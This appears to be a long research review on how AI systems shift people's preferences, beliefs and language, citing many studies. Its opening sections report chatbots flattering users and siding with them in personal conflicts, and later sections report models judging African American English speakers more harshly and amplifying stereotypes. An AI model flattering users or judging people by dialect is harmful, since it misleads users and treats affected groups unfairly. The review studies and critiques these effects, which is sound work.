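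A shift towards AI isn't harmful just because it departs from what people wanted before, as the models of preference change in simulated recommenders also showed. Someone who has never confided in a chatbot can only guess what it is like. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted a human and got an AI raised their opinion of the emotional support it could offer. A widower who can't sleep and has nobody to call at three in the morning may be better off for finding out that a chatbot helps.

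But what he learns may be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Feeling understood may be enough for someone who wants comfort, but someone deciding whether to leave her husband also needs to know whether the chatbot would have agreed with anything she said.

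One reasonable test is whether people would keep their new preference if they knew how readily the chatbot takes the user's side. People who want a patient listener probably would, but those who want an impartial judge might not. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest studying whether telling people about a chatbot's style, or warning them about its effects, would change which chatbot they choose.

Other people are affected too. A sister who never gets her apology loses something even if her brother is delighted with his chatbot, and friends may miss being asked for advice. In the first of Ibrahim's studies, one group rated the importance of various kinds of support from someone close to them, and another group did the same for an AI. The first group rated emotional support much higher on average. This suggests that people look to each other for comfort more than to AI, so anyone who drifts away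 from friends without deciding to may come to regret it. So far, the trials have found changes in intentions and satisfaction but have not found that people spend less time with others, and in Ibrahim's trial people's mood was no worse with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral or challenging one. For the typical user, the shift so far looks more like a reason to keep watching than a proven harm. People in distress may face more serious risks, since Cheng and colleagues note that news reports have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions and suicide.

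### Changing the training and testing the result

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when users like the model. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such tests before release.

A good test must distinguish flattery from leniency. One way is to describe the same conflict to the model from each person's side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) uses this method among others. A model that is only lenient might excuse minor faults, but it shouldn't tell each person that they are in the right. Other tests have a user repeatedly challenge a correct answer to see whether the model gives in.

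Anthropic has reported progress from changing the training data. In the conversations behind its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sycophancy was most common in those about spirituality, at 38%, according to the passage Willison quotes. Conversations about relationships came next. Kerns's *Selling Sycophancy* summarises the likely reasons: users pushed back against Claude more often in these conversations (21%, compared with 15% overall), emotions ran high, and Claude heard only the user's side.

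Anthropic then created training data for such situations. To test the results, it gave newer models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded what they wrote next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and that it also improved in other areas. This suggests that sycophancy in chatbots is avoidable. However, the company tested its own models, and it measured what they wrote, not whether users made better decisions.

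Other recent models still give in easily. Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy first, and with instructions to agree with the user.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct answers when the user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

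A few sentences of instructions therefore made the model much harder to sway. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one, they found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They didn't like the flattering versions any better than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small differences, including any in how often people changed their opinions.

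These ratings suggest that companies have little reason to make chatbots much more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann reached a similar conclusion. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and 102 models from 17 companies showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. But the same ratings also give companies little reason to make chatbots less flattering. Letting users choose a style would do little to reduce flattery, since most of Ibrahim's participants picked the flattering chatbot.

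A chatbot might do better to present the other person's view than to tell the user off. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often than critical ones did, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise. For the man who skipped the dinner, the chatbot could ask how long his sister had been planning it. That seems kinder than telling him he was wrong, and less likely to drive users away.

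The evidence suggests this may not be enough, though. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot already presented several perspectives, and people who used it blamed the other person about as much as people who had been flattered. Perhaps a chatbot has to ask the user to imagine the other person's feelings, or say plainly when the user seems to be at fault. For a fair test, researchers would compare all these approaches with no chatbot, and ask a few weeks later whether anyone had apologised.

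Shi and colleagues suggest another remedy, aimed more at reliance than at flattery. When a conversation turns emotional, the chatbot could encourage the user to talk to someone in their life as well. The researchers haven't tested this, but their experiments give some hope, since a short conversation with a stranger made many people more willing to confide in a human next time.

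## Biased systems that make their users more biased

A sycophantic chatbot mostly repeats a user's opinion back to them. Other systems learn a slight error from one group of people, amplify it and pass it on to people who didn't share it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced such an error from people to an algorithm and back to people.

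### How a small error grew

Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. The faces were computer blends of sad and happy expressions, so every group had a correct answer, and exactly half of the groups were more sad than happy. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, so they seem to have corrected themselves.

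The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad", although only half of the groups were.

Finally, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the 300 trials with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the trials where the two answers differed. Their first answers also drifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. They had learned the network's bias rather than copied its answers, because they gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces.

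The network increased the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which ones, a network trained to match as many answers as possible will label every picture "sad", because that matches 53% of the answers. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of answers. The table gives bias as the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

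| Answers used for training | Correct answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for a few switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's own | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

People didn't enlarge the bias in this way. A separate group studied 100 of the original participants' answers, then judged new faces. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the people they had learned from. When another 50 people saw this group's answers instead of the network's, their judgements didn't detectably change. They switched 11% of their answers after a disagreement, compared with 33% among people who saw the network's answers.

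Part of the difference came from what people believed about their adviser. When the researchers told one group that the network's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3%. When they told another group that human answers came from an AI, the share rose from 49.0% to 54.6%, although the same kind of human advice had no lasting effect when it was correctly labelled.

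Working with an accurate algorithm can also improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, they overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people spent longer with a single algorithm. It was reasonable for participants to learn from a machine that might be better at the task than they were, but they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two had influenced them equally.

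### When bias grows, settles or fades

Glickman and Sharot didn't train a new network on the answers of the people who had drifted, so they demonstrated each half of a feedback loop but not a loop running for several rounds.

An invented example shows what could happen next. A company's assessors overrate male applicants by 2 points out of 100. Every year the company trains a model on their latest ratings, and the model triples whatever bias it finds. The assessors give equal weight to the model's score and to what they would have thought without it. In the first year the model overrates men by 6 points, so the assessors end up at (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. The next model overrates men by 12, and the assessors move to (2 + 12) / 2 = 7. In general,

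next bias = (1 − k) × own bias + k × g × current bias

where k is the weight people give to the model, g is the number of times the model multiplies the bias, and "own bias" is the bias people would have if they worked alone. The table keeps k at 0.5.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model triples the bias (g = 3) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11.5 | 18.3 | As biased as the scale allows |
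| Model adds 60% (g = 1.6) | 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Model adds 60%, but new assessors have no bias of their own | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Accurate model (g = 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If k × g is more than 1, bias grows from year to year. If it is less than 1, bias settles at a fixed level, or fades if people have no bias of their own to add. A model can therefore exaggerate every bias it learns without causing bias to keep growing, as long as people don't rely on it too heavily.

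In the experiment with faces, the network multiplied the bias by about 5, and by the last block new participants had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias. So k × g was nearly 4, well into the range where bias grows. But neither k nor g would stay fixed. The network can't answer "more sad" more than 100% of the time, its multiplier depends on how inconsistent people's answers are, and people may stop trusting a model once its errors become obvious.

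### Pictures of managers, doctors and cleaners

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used product that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. Before and after seeing a selection of these images, participants looked at photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was about 7 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 13.

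The pictures clearly influenced people's choices, even though each set of three was on screen for only a second and a half. Whether the choices became less accurate is less clear. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race, so 38% is not obviously wrong as the share for White men. Glickman and Sharot accept that the question has no definitive right answer, but they argue from demographic data that White men should not be the standard choice.

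In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) examined the output of Stable Diffusion XL, a later version, in more detail. They generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. Doctors and professors were overwhelmingly male, while cleaners and security guards were mostly Black. None of the pictures generated for "terrorist" showed a White person. The model also homogenised Middle Eastern men, making them look very similar and giving nearly all of them beards and traditional clothes.

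The training data explain only part of this. Men and women appeared equally often in a sample of that data, but 65% of the model's pictures of "a person" showed men. White people made up 63% of the sample but only 47% of the pictures.

AlDahoul and colleagues then showed people six generated faces and asked, for example, what percentage of American accountants are men. People who had seen only men gave higher estimates than people who had seen no pictures, and people who had seen three men and three women gave lower ones. Similar experiments on Middle Eastern men's beards and women's headcovers had the same result. But all-White pictures didn't significantly raise estimates of how many people in a profession were White. Telling people that the pictures came from an AI made no difference.

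### Younger women and older men

Age is useful for studying stereotypes because researchers can compare pictures with official records. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. US census data show no such difference in the workforce as a whole. Nine language models had learned the same association from text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, occupations and social roles that were more strongly associated with men were more strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

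To test whether such pictures change beliefs, the researchers asked 459 Americans to search Google and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Some searched for pictures of the occupations and chose a photograph for each, while the rest searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Those who searched for unrelated things already guessed that people in occupations they considered female were 2.15 years younger than people in occupations they considered male. Among those who searched for the occupations, the gap was about 0.8 years wider between occupations for which they had chosen a photograph of a woman and those for which they had chosen one of a man. The researchers assigned the searches at random, but participants chose the photographs themselves, so the extra 0.8 years may partly reflect the ideas that guided their choice.

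The same team had ChatGPT, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for invented applicants with male or female names. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When it scored the résumés out of 100, it favoured older applicants. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. This difference is tiny, but it could still decide the order of two similar applicants. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

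None of these studies tested how the pictures affect what people think of themselves. AlDahoul and colleagues argue that repeated stereotypes could lower self-esteem and discourage people from some careers, and an article by Dylan Walsh raises the possibility that children will form biased ideas about who becomes a doctor. Both concerns are reasonable, but the evidence so far is about people's beliefs about others. Research on Instagram shows that images of idealised bodies can change how viewers see themselves, but pictures of male accountants may not have the same effect.

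### Errors that stayed after the AI had gone

People who learn a system's bias may keep it after the system is removed. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at tissue samples and decided whether dark or light cells were more common, since a majority of one colour meant that the patient was ill. A simulated AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

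The table shows how often people misclassified these 40/60 samples in two of the experiments, each with just under 200 participants.

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| AI, then alone (later experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then AI (later experiment) | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. They also tended to make it on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised them on. In the later experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice.

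Vicente and Matute describe this influence as long-term, but the second part of each experiment followed in the same session. The error rate roughly halved in one experiment and hardly fell in the other, so it is unclear how fast the habit would fade. Participants also got no feedback on whether their answers were right. A doctor who repeated the same mistake would sometimes find out from a later test or when the patient came back.

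### Reversing a stereotype

A system can also counter people's biases. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, report four experiments with 782 people, who looked at photographs of strangers and chose the character traits that seemed to fit. The researchers already had ratings of how strongly people associated each trait with men or women. Without advice, participants favoured traits associated with the gender of the person in the photograph.

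Participants then got recommendations that they believed came from an AI. When these followed the stereotype, participants' choices became more stereotyped. When the recommendations went against it, participants reversed their bias and gave women the more "masculine" traits.

Advice that challenged the stereotype influenced participants less than advice that followed it. In the larger of the two experiments that used bare recommendations, participants' choices reflected 29% of the bias in the first kind of advice and 46% of the bias in the second. Participants accepted masculine traits for women as readily as feminine ones, but resisted feminine traits for men. This resistance weakened when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote a short character description instead of naming traits. The researchers measured choices only while the advice was on screen, so the experiments can't show whether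 either effect would last.

This reversal swapped one stereotype for another, as when someone who used to think women less assertive than men comes to think them more assertive because a machine suggested it. It did not correct participants' judgements, because nobody can read a stranger's character from a photograph. Allan and colleagues also tried neutral traits, which comes closer to a correction. These eliminated the bias in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom in its wording and participants followed its suggestions less.

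Where the real figure is known, we can test whether advice corrects people or steers them, for example by checking whether it brings a user's estimate of women's ages closer to the census or pushes it past. Racially balanced pictures can fail this test. In the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, the "inclusive" pictures of journalists showed one person from each of six racial groups. Anyone who took them as a fair sample of American journalists would conclude that only one in six is White, which is far too low. The researchers count any fall in the estimated White share as a reduction in bias, without comparing it with the real figure.

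There are other good reasons to show a varied set of faces. A careers website might want to help girls imagine themselves as pilots, and nobody reads its pictures as statistics. This is still an attempt to influence people, even if most of us would approve of it, and the site should be willing to say so. As with recommender systems that change people's tastes, we can't tell whether a change is good just by measuring it.

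### Do the results carry over to real decisions?

The closest evidence comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 kinds of job, with or without help from a simulated AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured.

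The experiment matters because companies often present human review as the safeguard. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review. Real systems can also be heavily biased. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research by Wilson and Caliskan in which LLMs screening résumés favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases. However, the experiment's participants weren't hiring for their own team, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee may look more carefully.

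Hiring also seems a likely place for a feedback loop. Models exaggerate bias most when the human judgements they learn from are inconsistent, as judgements of applicants are, and an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. If a company trains its next model on decisions that the last model influenced, little in the data will reveal the exaggerated bias.

Doctors usually get more feedback than Vicente and Matute's volunteers did, and they know far more about their work than the volunteers knew about an invented syndrome. But expertise doesn't fully protect them. Vicente and Matute cite one experiment in which wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants, and another in which biased advice swayed both experts and laypeople on how to respond to a mental health emergency. These experiments show that professionals follow bad advice, but not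 that they keep making the same errors once the advice stops.

The search experiment is the most realistic in one respect, because participants used the real Google. But they gave their estimates right after choosing a picture. In ordinary life, someone who looks up "accountant" also knows a few accountants, and her impression may fade before she next thinks about them. Pictures may still influence people more than words do, since people process them faster and remember them better, according to *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024).

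Nobody has yet followed people for weeks to see whether any of these biases last. Glickman and Sharot name this as an open question. The experiments are good evidence that people pick up a system's bias quickly, but much weaker evidence that this is making whole societies more prejudiced.

### Which remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for making models more accurate. Accurate models remove the source of the bias, and in the dot task they improved people's own judgement. But a model that is accurate on average can still make systematic errors. Vicente and Matute's AI was right about 50 of 60 samples, which probably made people more likely to trust it on the ten it got wrong. Developers therefore need to check accuracy separately for each group or type of case. They also need a standard other than past human decisions. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on the true answers,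 it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers who studied age and gender criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters. A check that counts only men and women would not detect that all the women are in their twenties. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* similarly distinguishes who appears in generated pictures from how the pictures present them.

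In every trial, Glickman and Sharot's participants judged before seeing the AI's answer, but their first judgements still drifted. Practice without the AI didn't help in Vicente and Matute's experiment either. Judging first should stop people from simply copying the AI's answer, and it might also slow the drift, but neither study compared it with seeing the answer first. To protect their independence, people may also need regular cases where they never see the AI's answer and later find out whether they were right.

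Those cases would also provide cleaner training data. Suppose the assessors in the invented company rated some applicants without help every year, and the company trained each new model only on those ratings. If their unaided bias stayed at 2 points, the model that triples it would still overrate men by 6 points every year, but assisted ratings would stay at 4 instead of climbing to 18. This is an extrapolation, and the approach would work less well if assessors carried the model's bias into their unaided ratings, as Vicente and Matute's participants did.

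Balanced output is practical for image generators. AlDahoul and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and picked one at random for every request. This produced nearly equal numbers of each group, even for descriptions such as "intelligent" that hadn't been part of the training. Users can also set the proportions, so a textbook publisher could match the census and a careers site could choose an even split. A second model, trained on more varied photographs, made faces within each group less alike. Labelling a picture as AI-generated did not change its effect on viewers.

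Making people think about their own prejudices may help a little. In the hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link social groups with good or bad qualities. The researchers' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, calls for funding for impact assessments and for rules that cover unintentional harm as well as deliberate discrimination. Chatbots are a poor source of advice on whether to use such tools, because the LLMs tested for *BiasLab* all favoured using AI in hiring.

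## Writing suggestions that favour Western and standard English

A writing assistant can introduce bias similar to an image generator's stereotypes, but into the user's own sentences, including those about her food, festivals and family, rather than into pictures she knows she didn't make.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four tasks: a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, of up to ten words, whenever they paused for a tenth of a second. The model was given the topic but not the writer's country.

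| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Writers with and without suggestions | 36 and 24 | 29 and 29 |
| Suggestions accepted, average per task | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Seconds per task, without and with suggestions | 278 and 180 | 232 and 161 |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

Overall, writers accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. The averages per task are higher because writers accepted a smaller share of suggestions in tasks where they saw many.

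Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant helped Americans more because each accepted suggestion sped them up more, but Indians saved at least as much time in total. They also argue that Indians had to correct suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. But their significance test treated 100 random resamples of the same data as independent observations. With 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 percentage points, so the data don't show a difference.

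### What the suggestions changed

There is better evidence that writing became more alike. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less.

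The assistant shifted Indians' writing towards American writing more than it shifted Americans' writing towards Indian writing. Indian essays written with the assistant were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were. American essays written with it were 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian essays than unaided American essays were. Indians also took more of their text from the assistant, which may explain part of this difference.

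Each essay appears in dozens of these comparisons, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty. But a separate test supports the same conclusion. A simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written a leave request 83% of the time when it was written without suggestions. For requests written with suggestions, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, since errors fell by about as much among Americans as among Indians.

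Two essays about Diwali illustrate the loss of detail. One participant, writing without the assistant, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another typed "My favorite festival is Di", and the assistant supplied "wali because of". The essay then gave "the lights and sweets" as the reason and ended with a time "filled with happiness and warmth". It mentions lamps and fireworks, but not the goddess. Different people wrote the two essays, so nobody knows what the second participant would have written without the assistant.

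It is less clear whether the assistant changed what people wrote about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none without them did. The paper also reports that 54% of Indians without suggestions chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of those with them. But in the paper's list of choices, 23 of the 36 Indians with suggestions (64%) chose an Indian figure. The 44% seems to count the 16 different names instead of the 23 people who chose them. On the corrected count, the assistant didn't draw Indians away from Indian celebrities, even though its first suggestions were almost all Western.

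### How a common phrase becomes the only suggestion

The assistant's first food suggestion for Indians was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Suppose that in a model's training data, "My favourite festival is" continues with Christmas 30% of the time, Diwali 10%, and dozens of other festivals the rest of the time. An autocomplete that shows only the most probable continuation will suggest Christmas 100% of the time. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated people's judgements of faces for much the same reason.

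According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters remove much of the African American English from training data, leaving it in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Later training can add to the problem, because the models that score replies often give text in this dialect lower scores.

Users can reject a suggestion, but accepting it takes only one key. In the experiment, people accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 16% in the last third, perhaps because the suggestions improved as the model had more text to work from. People who type quickly have some protection, since more than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second as the writer kept typing.

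If people publish the resulting text, developers may train later models on it, and the training data would then contain even more of the common phrases. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this loop, but their experiment covers only one pass through it.

### Measuring sameness

Homogenisation is a property of a group of texts, so nobody can detect it by reading one essay. A simple measure takes each pair of texts, divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in both, and averages the results:

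similarity = average of (shared words / all different words)

The table applies it to three invented notes about Diwali, leaving out small words such as "we" and "and".

| Writer | Alone | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A | light lamps, worship Lakshmi | light lamps, enjoy family gatherings |
| B | draw rangoli, burst crackers | burst crackers, enjoy family gatherings |
| C | eat sweets, light lamps | eat sweets, enjoy family gatherings |

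Without suggestions, A and C share two of six different words (0.33) and the other pairs share none, so the average is 0.11. With suggestions, every pair shares three of seven different words, so the average is 0.43. The new notes are all true and pleasant to read, but Lakshmi and the rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground) no longer appear in any of them.

Counting words misses synonyms, so researchers usually compare meanings. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had an LLM list the main ideas in essays by 247 people and measured how similar those ideas were. Average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), a small but statistically significant difference. The assistant also raised the essays' quality scores by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but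 GPT-5.2, one of the two assistants, marked the essays.

### Judging people by their dialect

An AI system that makes writing more alike excludes people when it works less well for them, pushes them to write like others or leaves their way of speaking out of its output. African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, is the best-studied case.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English (AAE) or standard American English and asked about the writer. One AAE text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard English counterpart began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they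 convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

The percentages are weak evidence of how real courts would decide, because no court would hold such a trial and several of the models were already old. The contrast between the models' responses to the dialect and their answers to direct questions matters more. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, but its associations with the dialect were all negative. Larger models were no less prejudiced against the dialect. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans but had no clear effect on how they judged the dialect.

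Newer models still do this. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts, with the same content within each pair. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAE.

| Question about the text or its writer | Change in percentage points | Models that moved this way |
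|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The models' answers on professionalism may accurately describe employers' prejudice, since "professional" partly means "what employers expect", but this doesn't excuse their answers on intelligence. Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by adding dialect features systematically, which may make the gaps larger than everyday writing would. When he changed only the names in a text, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. He suspects that developers have corrected name bias, which auditors look for, but not dialect bias, which they seldom test.

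Employers who use an LLM to shortlist applicants will often have it compare them, which seems to make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated them separately. The 2,019 pairs came from a collection that Hofmann and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

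Writing suggestions can also favour standard English over a user's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models gave to African American English (AAE) and standard continuations of the same text. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room", and all six favoured standard continuations overall. An autocomplete built on such a model would keep nudging AAE speakers towards standard English, even in a message to a friend.

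### Worse answers for less fluent English

People who write in a second language also get worse service, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls a "quality-of-service harm". In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had an LLM translate each of a set of real chatbot requests from Chinese speakers into English at several levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models.

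The answers rarely repeated spelling or grammar mistakes from the prompts, but badly organised prompts got less well organised answers, and prompts with a poor vocabulary got answers with a poorer one. The researchers scored prompts from 1 to 4 on several aspects of English. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. At 0.14 points each, a prompt three points worse would get an answer 0.42 points worse, twice the gain of about 0.21 points from using a model ten times larger.

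Part of this penalty comes from the content of the prompts rather than their English. The researchers' weakest prompts were vague and undeveloped, and a human assistant would struggle with them too. Another LLM graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). Still, fluency mattered even when the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings, and someone who turns to a chatbot because her English is weak can't easily write more fluent prompts.

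Switching from English to their own language may not help users. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that LLMs gave consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. To check that the LLM grading the answers wasn't just biased against Hindi, the researchers translated answers between English and Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

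*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took test questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties of English. When questions from one general-knowledge test were reworded in Chicano English, the models got 5% to 11% of them wrong. Some of these errors might have followed any rewording, because scores that start at 100% can only fall.

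### Do people start to talk like chatbots?

"Delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" became more common in research papers after ChatGPT's release. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) traces the overuse of such words to training on human feedback, and cites an estimate that researchers used an LLM on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people are adopting these words themselves, because a scientist can paste in a polished paragraph without adopting its vocabulary.

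Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation for *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), a study they have since extended. They estimated how common each word typical of ChatGPT would have been without it, using a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release (interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

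This is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can't show whether speakers picked up a word from a chatbot, a paper or another podcast. The change also partly reversed, and by the latest months in the data, "delve" had fallen to 15% below the estimate. Newer models use it less, and people may avoid it now that it sounds like AI.

The same team tested causation directly in a randomised experiment. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and used one of two names for an object, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People copy each other's words to a similar degree, but one chatbot talks to millions of people, so its word choices could spread much further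 than one person's. The experiment followed participants only for minutes, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months.

A broader claim, which attracted attention in August 2026, is that people who deal with humanlike robots take on robotlike traits themselves. University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* calls this "robotoid humanness". The Star's *Scientists warn about a creepy new AI side effect on humans* (2026) explains that a customer may drop slang and metaphor and reduce her problem to its simplest terms after a bot misunderstands her. Selcen Ozturkcan of Linnaeus University told ScienceAlert that "in time the consumer internalizes the exchange".

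Most people who have struggled to make an automated helpline understand them will recognise the first step. There is no direct evidence yet for the second, in which the habit changes how people see themselves or talk to others. Politis' *Could Artificial Intelligence Be Changing the Way We Communicate?* acknowledges that it is theoretical, with no experiment or long-term observation. Researchers could test the second step by randomly giving people a bot that understands only plain requests or one that copes with slang, then recording how they talk to a person.

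### What second-language writers gain

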